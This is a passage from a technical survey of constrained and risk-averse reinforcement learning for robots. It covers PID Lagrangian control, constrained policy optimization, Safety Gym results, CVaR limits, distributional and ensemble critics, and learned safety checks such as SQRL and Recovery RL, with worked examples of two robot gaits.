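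Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw such swings, or a slow recovery from an overshoot, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. They recognised the multiplier update as what control engineers call integral control, in which the correction depends on the accumulated past error. A multiplier that lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. Their remedy is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which is standard in industry:

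$$\lambda=\big(K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)_+$$

Here $\Delta=C(\pi)-d$ is the current overrun, and $I$, which cannot go below zero, is the running sum of overruns. The term $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The outer subscript replaces a negative result with zero. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary method.

The proportional term shrinks as soon as the cost starts to fall, so the penalty eases before the accumulated sum has fallen, which damps the swings. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the budget.

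When a simulated four-legged robot had to press buttons, the proportional term damped the swings at budgets from 50 to 200. On another task with the same robot, Stooke and colleagues varied the integral gain $K_I$ over a wide range. A high gain removed the swings without the other terms, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and returns fell. With the proportional term, some runs achieved a combination of high returns and few violations that the ordinary method did not match at any gain.

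*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, however, reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. *CSPO* (2026) is a more recent attempt to reduce oscillations and return to the budget faster after a violation.

### Constrained policy optimization

Lagrangian training lets many policies exceed the budget before the multiplier is large enough to prevent it. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to keep every policy during training close to the budget. Their algorithm, CPO, calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update.

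To do this, CPO has to predict the cost of a new policy $\pi'$ from data that the robot gathered with the current policy $\pi$. The prediction relies on the cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$. This is the extra cost to expect if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. The difficulty is that the new policy will also lead the robot to different states. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the error this causes:

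$$C(\pi')-C(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\Big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\Big]$$

The states $s$ come from $\rho^{\pi}$, the distribution of states that the current policy visits. $D_{TV}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in a state, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions.

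An update that kept the whole right-hand side within the remaining budget would be safe in theory. But the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 198 when $\gamma=0.99$, so the steps would be tiny. CPO leaves out the second term and limits the size of the change directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta$$

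$A^{\pi_k}$ is the corresponding advantage for reward, and $\bar D_{KL}$ is another measure of the average difference between the policies. The policies within distance $\delta$ of the current one form the trust region. For an exact solution of this problem, a weaker guarantee survives:

$$C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the permitted excess is $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If the cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing once $\epsilon_C$ passes about 0.07.

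The practical version of CPO weakens the guarantee further. It replaces the return and cost with linear approximations and the trust region with a quadratic one, and it estimates all three from a limited number of episodes. The proposed step may therefore exceed the cost limit, so CPO shortens it until the estimated cost is acceptable. If no step within the trust region meets the limit, CPO ignores reward and only reduces cost. In most of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues also created a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

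"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with a Lagrangian method on two kinds of simulated task. In one, a point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid ran in circles within a safe zone. In the other, the point robot and the ant collected apples among bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. The ant's cost stayed near the limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates, and then spiked because the multiplier that weights the cost penalty could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot safe but could greatly reduce its return.

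CPO also takes a lot of computation, because each update involves a large matrix that describes how the network's parameters affect its actions. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) avoids that matrix by first finding the best new policy without regard to the network, then fitting the network to that policy. It reports higher returns than CPO, with costs approximately within the limit.

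### Safety Gym and its successors

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) reversed CPO's early result in a larger test. It introduced Safety Gym, which has three simulated robots: a point that turns and drives, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. The layout changes at random every episode. Each combination of robot and task has two difficulty levels, which gives 18 constrained environments.

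Each step with an unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25, so the robot is allowed to be unsafe in up to 2.5% of steps. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per task. The results in the table are scaled so that ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, scores 1. Excess cost counts only the cost above the budget.

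| Algorithm | Return, all 18 tasks | Excess cost, all 18 tasks | Return, Doggo | Excess cost, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the budget, while CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost. Achiam, one of Ray's coauthors, was also the lead author on CPO, so bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's result to its approximation errors and suspect that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the extra penalty for predicted danger, which had almost fully compensated for these errors in the original experiments. They tuned each method by hand and caution that the results may not show any of them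 at its best.

The Doggo columns are the most relevant to walking robots. Both Lagrangian methods kept the robot close to its cost limit, but it accomplished almost nothing. PPO without a cost limit learned to walk and perform the tasks, so the robot was capable of them. Low cost alone can therefore be a misleading sign of progress, because a robot that barely moves meets most limits.

Safety Gym depended on software that its developers stopped supporting after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym and added a racing car, an ant, tasks with a speed limit, camera-based tasks and pairs of robotic hands. The release included a library of 16 algorithms, and the paper analyses their performance in 54 environments. In the speed-limit tasks, reward and cost conflict directly because the robot earns more reward by moving faster.

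Results from 2026 conflict on whether Lagrangian methods stay within their cost limits. In *SteinGate* (2026), the Lagrangian baselines exceed the limit for long periods, and CPO stays close to or above it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) reports that PPO-Lagrangian and CPO generally meet a cost limit of 25, though their costs vary more around it than those of the method the paper proposes. In the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian is the safest baseline and the only one to meet every cost limit at the second and third levels.

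*SteinGate* and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* each present a new method, so there was more reason to tune that method than the baselines. The tasks also differ. Stooke and colleagues could produce or remove swings by changing a single gain, so a result for PPO-Lagrangian depends partly on its settings. The limit on acceptable cost varies too. In its speed-limit tests, *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* selects the highest-return policy among those whose cost is at most 25 plus a tolerance.

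### Constraints on walking robots

Kim and colleagues make the clearest case for constraints on legged hardware in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot to cross difficult terrain, in simulation and on physical machines. Each reward had only three terms, and more than ten constraints handled the other requirements, including the robots' physical limits and the style of their gait. They adjusted a single reward coefficient to suit different robots. Most of the constraints carry over unchanged or come from the robot's specifications. For example, a constraint that requires a trot applies to any quadruped, and software can read the joint limits from the file that describes the robot.

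Their algorithm uses a barrier in place of a multiplier. For each constraint $i$ with cost $C_i$ and budget $d_i$, it adds a term proportional to

$$\log\big(d_i-C_i(\pi)\big)$$

to the training goal. This falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, so the policy has a strong incentive to stay inside. But the logarithm has no value once the policy is over budget, and a robot that has not yet learned to walk is over most of its budgets. Kim and colleagues therefore set each limit according to what the current policy can achieve and use it to guide the policy towards the real limit. A single network estimates all the costs at once, which saves memory and computation.

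They also report that their controller was safer and performed better than an earlier constrained one by Gangapurwala and colleagues, which treated several limits as rewards with hand-set coefficients. However, they present constraints more as a way to save engineers work than to make robots safer, and they consider safe exploration unimportant when the robot learns in a simulator.

*CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", is simpler. When the robot breaks a constraint during training, the episode ends with some probability, and the robot then loses its future reward. The method needs only small changes to PPO and no extra computation. A physical Solo-12 quadruped learned to cross challenging terrain with it.

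The possible loss of reward still acts as an implicit penalty. In Jeon and colleagues' humanoid experiment, termination could forfeit about 1,500 in reward, so a 1% chance of it would lower the expected reward by about 15, as much as the robot could earn in one perfect step. A 10% chance would lower it by about 150. The designer has to choose how termination depends on the violation, and *CaT* leaves a more principled way of choosing this to future work.

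### Whether a budget is easier to choose than a weight

Unlike a weight, a budget has a plain meaning before training starts, such as one fall in 50 episodes. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right weight. In CPO's ant task, a fixed penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. The two gaits behave similarly. Training on the slippery floor with the same budget of 0.02 would bring the multiplier to about 21, compared with 86 on the dry floor, and the engineer would not have to know either number.

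Beyond some point, more safety also usually brings little benefit. Even if a fall in 2% of episodes is acceptable, a penalty of 100 makes the robot use the slow gait every time and give up 1.29 for safety the engineer did not ask for. Ray and colleagues add that a limit is easier to reuse than a reward. A rule against striking people applies to any job the robot might do, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another.

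The engineer still has to choose the multiplier's starting value and step size. Suitable values depend on the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by 10 makes the correct multiplier 10 times larger. Stooke and colleagues found that changing the reward scale affected training considerably. They largely removed this effect by rescaling the influence of cost on each update to match that of reward. Training was then almost identical when rewards were 10 times larger or smaller. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of reward terms to three, but the engineer still has to set a limit for each of their constraints.

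A budget can also be impossible to meet. If the engineer allows falls in only 0.4% of episodes, neither gait is feasible. The multiplier then keeps rising, and the reward counts for less and less. An engineer who does not know the lowest achievable fall rate may discover only by training that the budget is impossible to meet.

A budget of zero causes a similar problem. Since costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero, which is why *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget to zero for all ten of its baselines. But then no policy can be under budget, so Slater's condition fails and the zero-gap theorem no longer applies. For the same reason, the ordinary multiplier can never decrease.

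Budgets are easier than weights to state, explain, and reuse on another robot, but algorithms still need tuning to meet them.

### What a budget permits

Even a training run that always meets its budget includes many violations. In Safety Gym, the point robot trains for 10,000 episodes, so a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode allows 250,000 in total. For Doggo, the total is 2.5 million. Most runs also exceed the budget at some point during training. The convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which can leave the robot over budget for many updates. According to Ray and colleagues, algorithms that learn only from recent experience also need new unsafe experiences to keep learning what is unsafe. Violations during training matter most when the robot learns on its own hardware.

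After training, a robot can meet its budget on average even if it always falls in certain situations. Suppose 2% of episodes begin at the top of a staircase, and the robot falls in all of those episodes and no others. It meets a budget of 0.02 exactly. The budget also applies only to the simulator in which the robot trained. The mixture of gaits that falls in 2% of episodes on the dry floor falls in 7% on the slippery one.

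An expected cost also doesn't distinguish many small accidents from a few severe ones with the same total cost. If cost measures damage, a budget of 0.02 per episode permits either 20 accidents of size 1 or a single accident of size 20 over 1,000 episodes. The severe accident is hard to detect in testing because it is rare. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* estimates each method's cost from 50 episodes, ten for each of five training runs. About 60% of such tests would miss an accident that happens on average once in 100 episodes.

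*Saute RL* reports costs that varied widely between episodes in a Safety Gym task where a car drives to a series of goals. During training, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of about 17 per episode, but one episode in ten had a cost of at least 51 and one in 100 had a cost of at least 64. With PID control, the average was lower, at about 14, but one episode in 100 had a cost of at least 83. Limiting conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of episodes, restricts these high-cost episodes directly, which limiting the overall average does not.

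## Limits on the worst outcomes: risk-averse learning

Suppose a robot has two gaits with the same average impact cost. The steady gait has a cost of 1 in every episode, while the erratic gait has a cost of 0 in 98% of episodes and 50 in the other 2%.

These gaits have the same expected cost, but they differ in conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. At $\alpha=5\%$, the steady gait has a CVaR of 1 because all its episodes cost the same. The erratic gait has a CVaR of 20 because its worst 5% of episodes are the 2% that cost 50 and another 3% that cost nothing. A CVaR limit of 10 would therefore allow the steady gait and rule out the erratic one, which an expected-cost budget cannot do.

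For a total episode cost $Z$, the formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{w}\Big\{w+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-w)^+\big]\Big\}$$

where $(Z-w)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold $w$, or zero if it does not. The best threshold is the value at risk (VaR), the lowest cost that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed. For the erratic gait, that is 0, and the formula gives $0+1/0.05=20$. The steady gait has a VaR of 1, so a comparison of VaRs would rate the erratic gait as safer. VaR ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are.

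At $\alpha=100\%$, CVaR is the ordinary average, and it approaches the worst possible cost as $\alpha$ shrinks. The erratic gait's CVaR is 10 at $\alpha=10\%$ and 50 at 2% or below. For returns, where higher is better, CVaR is the average of the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Some papers use $\alpha$ for the confidence level instead, so their 95% means the worst 5%.

### When every failure costs the same

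If a fall is the only cost and always costs 1, CVaR adds nothing to an expected-cost limit. With a fall probability of $p$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min(1,\;p/\alpha)$$

At $\alpha=5\%$ on the dry floor, the fast gait from the earlier example falls in 4% of episodes and has a CVaR of 0.8, while the slow gait falls in 0.5% and has a CVaR of 0.1. A CVaR limit of 0.4 allows falls in at most 2% of episodes, as does an expected-cost budget of 0.02. On the slippery floor, the fast gait's CVaR is 1, the maximum, which is the same as for a robot that falls in every episode.

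CVaR is useful when the cost varies, as with landing force, repair bills or the number of unsafe steps. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-step example. At each step, the program can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, with no reward or cost. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 has an expected cost of 1.8, within a budget of 1.95. But in 81% of episodes it moves twice, for a total cost of 2. A CVaR limit of 1.95 at $\alpha=5\%$ would rule this policy out, because the worst 5% of its episodes have an average cost of 2.

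### Learning from the worst episodes

One way to enforce a CVaR limit is to run many episodes and penalise the most expensive ones. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, extend the Lagrangian method to do this. Written in terms of reward, one training cycle runs as follows:

1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy and record each return $R_j$ and cost $C_j$.
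2. Raise the threshold $w$ if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes cost at least $w$, and lower it if fewer do.
3. Change the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\xi_j)\Big[R_j-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,(C_j-w)^+\Big]$$

4. Raise the multiplier $\lambda$ if the estimated CVaR is over the limit, and lower it otherwise.

$\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\xi_j)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes episode $\xi_j$ more likely. Episodes below the threshold count only for their return, while those above it also incur a penalty proportional to the excess. Chow and colleagues prove that this method converges to a locally optimal policy if the threshold adapts fastest and the multiplier slowest. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, and their experiments concern optimal stopping and online advertising rather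 than robots.

CVaR is hard to estimate because few episodes provide information about the tail. Suppose an engineer tests the erratic gait in 100 episodes. At $\alpha=5\%$, the estimated CVaR is ten times the number of severe episodes, up to a maximum of 50. The true value is 20, but the estimate is 0 with probability 13%, 10 with probability 27%, and 30 or more with probability 32%. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many episodes. The policy update is noisy for the same reason, and its penalty term multiplies each excess by $1/\alpha$, or 20.

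In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) reduce the noise in two ways. They clip the penalty's effect on each update, as PPO does for reward, so a few terrible episodes cannot change the policy drastically. They also cut episodes short and use a network to estimate the remaining return, which yields more samples. In their simulated quadruped, a version without these changes was unstable and learned more slowly.

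### Predicting the distribution of costs

A critic is a network that predicts future return or cost from the robot's current situation. An ordinary safety critic predicts the average cost, while a distributional safety critic predicts the distribution of possible costs. The algorithm can calculate CVaR from that distribution without needing a new batch of complete episodes each time.

Yang and colleagues build such a critic into soft actor-critic and call the result worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC). One network predicts the mean cost $Q$ and another the variance $V$. If costs follow a normal distribution,

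$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=Q+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. At $\alpha=5\%$, this is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. The algorithm compares this number with the budget and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier accordingly.

Accident costs are often far from normally distributed. The erratic gait has a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 7, so the formula gives a CVaR of 15.4 at $\alpha=5\%$, but the true value is 20. At $\alpha=2\%$ it gives 17.9, but the true value is 50. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in a follow-up, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, that the normal approximation may underestimate cost. Their alternative critic predicts quantiles, the cost levels below which given shares of outcomes fall, so it does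 not assume a shape for the cost distribution. They report more conservative behaviour and better control of risk when costs are not normally distributed.

A quantile critic can still miss rare accidents. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is the 98.4th percentile. If an accident happens in 1% of episodes and the other episodes have zero cost, all 32 quantiles are zero, even if the critic estimates them perfectly.

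The critic's advantage over other constrained methods is less certain. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proposes an alternative to WCSAC and reports that it had similar costs and higher rewards in most test environments. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), the policy and critic both take $\alpha$ as an input, so an engineer can make the robot more or less cautious without retraining it.

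### Chance and ignorance

The fast gait sometimes ends in a fall on a dry floor, however well the engineer knows the robot. This randomness within a known model is called aleatoric uncertainty. Not knowing whether the floor is dry or slippery is epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance about which model is correct, and a few steps may resolve it. A distributional critic trained only in a dry-floor simulator learns only about aleatoric uncertainty, so it can predict the costs on a dry floor perfectly and still be wrong about a slippery one.

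Ensembles are a common way to estimate uncertainty caused by a lack of data. The engineer trains several neural networks to predict the robot's next state. Their predictions should be similar where training data are plentiful, so disagreement signals that the robot is in unfamiliar conditions. The method can miss these conditions if all the networks make the same mistake.

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARL, an early robot-control method of this kind. CARL trains an ensemble of predictive models in many simulated environments. The models get no information about which environment the robot is in, so their predictions must cover all of them. In a new environment, a planner uses the ensemble to simulate sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. New data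 gradually make the predictions more precise.

Zhang and colleagues tested two cautious ways to score action sequences. The first averages the worst half of a sequence's predicted rewards (CVaR at $\alpha=50\%$). The second averages all the predicted rewards and subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes, such as a car touching the edge of the road. The penalty at each step depends on the share of networks that predict a catastrophe is likely.

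The catastrophe penalty worked better than the worst-half score. In a simulation of a running robot with a disabled front foot, it had the fewest catastrophes and reached a reward of about 1,400 after ten episodes, compared with nearly 1,200 for the same kind of planner without caution and 750 for the worst-half score. In a driving task, the training cars were at most 0.1 units wide and the widest test car was 0.2. Only the planner with the catastrophe penalty could make the turn with the widest car, by driving more slowly and taking a wider path. When a simulated hand had to rotate two balls, the worst-half score led to more drops than planning without caution. Low reward was therefore a poor substitute for a separate measure of danger. In a balancing task with poles at least 1.5 units long, however, nearly every method failed in every episode, and CARL only delayed the failure.

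### CVaR as a worst case over reweighted outcomes

CVaR has a second formula, its dual form, which connects chance with model error:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\frac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1$$

Here $\xi$ is a weight on each outcome. An imaginary opponent can make any outcome up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. At $\alpha=5\%$, the opponent can multiply the erratic gait's 2% chance of a severe impact by 20, to 40%. The expected cost is then $0.4\times 50=20$, the same CVaR as before.

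Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, apply this to individual steps of an episode. The opponent multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by chosen factors, and the product of these factors along any path must not exceed a budget of $1/\alpha$. They prove that the worst expected cost under this budget equals the CVaR. With a budget of 20, the opponent could make one slip 20 times as likely, or raise the probability of a bad transition by about 0.6% at each of 500 steps. The budget prevents it from choosing the worst case at every step, as it can in some robust methods that use an uncertainty set (a chosen collection of possible dynamics).

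*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) extends the result to planning when the correct model is uncertain. The opponent then reweights both the models and the chance events within them, under a single budget of $1/\alpha$.

A low CVaR therefore protects against some model errors. Moving the fast gait from the dry floor to the slippery one multiplies its falls by 3.75, which is within the limit of 20. But reweighting cannot add an outcome that never happens in the simulator, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. If the simulated motors never overheat, even a very small $\alpha$ gives no protection against overheating.

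### The return given up for caution

Zeng and Dixit measured how much performance is lost to caution on a Unitree Go2 quadruped. They trained policies on flat simulated ground to maximise expected return, with a lower limit on the CVaR of the return and no separate measure of safety. The limit rose as the policy improved and stayed just above the CVaR it achieved, so it constantly pushed the policy to improve its worst returns rather than serving as a safety standard.

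Three policies were then tested on the physical robot. All three succeeded every time on flat ground. The tests also included a ramp, which was new to the robot, and artificial grass that hid soft cones 11 centimetres high.

| Policy | Flat: reward per second | Ramp: success | Ramp: reward per second | Grass: success | Grass: reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 5% | 1.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.01 |
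| CVaR, α = 25% | 1.31 | 70% | 1.32 | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 1.35 | 30% | 1.18 | 55% | 1.09 |

On flat ground, the most cautious policy earned 22% less reward than PPO, while the moderate one earned 3% less, a difference well within the variation between trials. The moderate policy did best on the ramp. The most cautious one often could not climb it, and at a higher commanded speed it sometimes stopped moving when a foot caught on a cone. Zeng and Dixit state that they ran 15 trials per policy and setting, but most of the ramp and grass percentages cannot result from 15 trials, so the success rates are approximate at best.

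More caution did not always help in simulation either. The tests covered eight changed conditions. The policy with $\alpha=5\%$ earned nearly twice PPO's average and worst-case return when the velocity readings drifted or the commands arrived 0.05 seconds late, but PPO did best on a 20-degree incline and with altered motor gains.

Because no single $\alpha$ was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit added a program that tries the three policies on the robot and increasingly picks the one with the highest reward. On flat ground and the ramp, it settled on one policy within about two minutes. On grass, it rejected the policy with $\alpha=5\%$, which had kept the robot upright most often but earned the least reward. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that choosing by reward overlooks safer policies that earn less.

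*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR to choose training conditions, leaving the reward and the PPO objective unchanged. A distributional safety critic predicts the cost of extreme tilt, legs folding close to the body, and contact with the thighs or shanks. Training returns more often to the terrain and disturbances with the highest predicted tail cost. The authors work for ANYbotics, which makes the ANYmal robots used in the experiments.

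In simulation, prioritising by tail cost gave an average success rate of 93.05%, compared with 90.40% when the same critic prioritised by mean cost. The tail version was better in five of six training runs, but the difference varied so much between runs that Ovinnikov and colleagues do not firmly attribute it to the use of tail cost. The critic did identify dangerous states, because in the 10% of states with the highest predicted tail cost, the robot's body hit something within two seconds 6.9 times as often as average.

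On a physical ANYmal-D, three policies per method each crossed a 25-centimetre step 100 times. The robot hit its shanks in 10.7% of crossings, compared with 29.0% for a method that prioritised conditions where the robot was learning fastest and 25.7% with no prioritising. On a staircase, another ANYmal policy had no shank collisions in 50 trips up and down, while the standard policy had collisions in 33. Both policies moved at nearly the same speed, so the reduction did not come from walking more slowly. Fifty clean trips are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 6%.

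The robot protected only the parts that the safety cost covered, and that cost did not include foot contact. On the step, its feet scuffed the surface 29.0 times per 100 crossings, about twice as often as with the method based on learning speed (14.3) and about as often as with no prioritising (31.0).

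## Learned checks that block or correct unsafe actions

Penalties, cost budgets and CVaR limits change the policy over many updates, but they don't block a dangerous command before it reaches the motors. The policy usually learns that an action is unsafe from failures that occur when the robot takes it. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out that these failures must happen often enough to affect the estimates for earlier decisions. A policy that finishes training within its limit may therefore have exceeded it thousands of times during training.

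A check on individual actions can improve safety both during and after training. The policy proposes a command, and the check estimates how dangerous the command is and replaces it if necessary. This estimate is often learned too, so it can also be wrong.

### Estimating the chance of failure

If the only cost is 1 for a failure, and a failure ends the episode, a safety critic predicts the chance of a future failure after an action. Its estimate follows the equation

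$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

where $c(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's action there. After each step, the program computes the right-hand side from the critic's current estimate for the next state and moves the estimate for $(s,a)$ towards it. High values spread backwards from a fall, first to the action just before it and then to earlier ones.

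The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ controls how far back from a fall the risk estimates spread. If a fall is certain to happen in $k$ steps, the action's value is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) use a default discount of 0.7 and block actions with a value above 0.1. The check therefore blocks an action when a fall is certain in six steps (a value of 0.118) but allows it when the fall is seven steps away (0.082). At 50 commands a second, six steps give the robot 0.12 seconds of warning.

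The discount also hides small risks that add up. If every action carries a 0.5% chance of an immediate fall, the critic's value is only about 0.012 and every action passes, yet the robot falls in 92% of 500-step episodes. A higher discount would count more of this risk. But Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that too high a discount spreads the estimated risk so widely that safe and unsafe states are hard to tell apart.

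### Rejecting risky actions

In Srinivasan and colleagues' method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), the robot first practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator. It learns a policy and a safety critic, which estimates the risk of each action. It then learns a harder task, using the critic to screen its actions. At each step, the program draws several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, and chooses among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

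In one test, a simulated Minitaur, a small quadruped, practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to walk at 0.4. With SQRL, it fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster speed, and with ordinary SAC it fell about three times as often. A simulated hand rotating a cube dropped it least often with SQRL, but performed the task better with ordinary SAC.

The threshold sets how much risk the robot takes. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the program went around the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2. A good threshold can be hard to choose. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares learned critics with the exact set of safe states for a simple moving object. SQRL's critic largely found the right set, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

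Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted chance of failure stays below $\epsilon$ throughout the second stage, under assumptions they make only for the proof. The critic must be exact, its training data must cover every state and action that comes up later, and a safe action must always exist. Any action that can cause immediate failure must do so with probability above $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the proof doesn't cover a robot with an action that makes it fall immediately one time in 20, and real robots have many such actions.

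A critic that is accurate for the dynamics it was trained on can also be wrong when those dynamics change. In the two-gait example, an undiscounted critic that is trained on the dry floor and blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of a fall would allow the fast gait, because the robot falls in only 4% of episodes there. It would still allow that gait on the slippery floor, where the rate is 15%. Srinivasan and colleagues tested some changes in dynamics in simulation, raising the Minitaur's foot friction by 25% for the second stage in one test and randomising its friction and masses in another. They report that SQRL still learned safely, but they leave its use on physical robots to future work.

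### Switching to a recovery policy

Discarding actions helps only if the policy proposes a safe one. *Recovery RL* trains a second policy for emergencies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy tries to minimise the critic's estimate of risk. The robot carries out

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a_{\text{task}})\le\epsilon\\ a_{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

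When the recovery policy takes over, the program records the result as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. The task policy can then learn which proposed actions lead to an interruption. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed its task.

The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded data that include failures. For a simulated task of lifting one block without toppling the others, Thananjeyan and colleagues used 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of which contained a violation. The method still performed well with 1,000 steps, but much worse without any advance training.

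The Recovery RL paper measured successes per violation during learning. In six simulated tasks, with ten runs per method, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method available in 2020. The paper also tested a physical da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. The robot had to use camera images to bring the tip of an arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method, over three runs each. The only other methods tested on the robot were a Lagrangian method and training with no constraint.

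These ratios exclude failures in the recorded data. The team deliberately steered the surgical robot's arm towards obstacles, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained violations. Such collisions are easier to control than those of a learning robot, but they still happen on the hardware the method is meant to protect.

In the block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already in control in more than 95% of the remaining violations. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure, perhaps sometimes because the critic detected it too late. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had missed the danger every time.

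### Overestimating the danger on purpose

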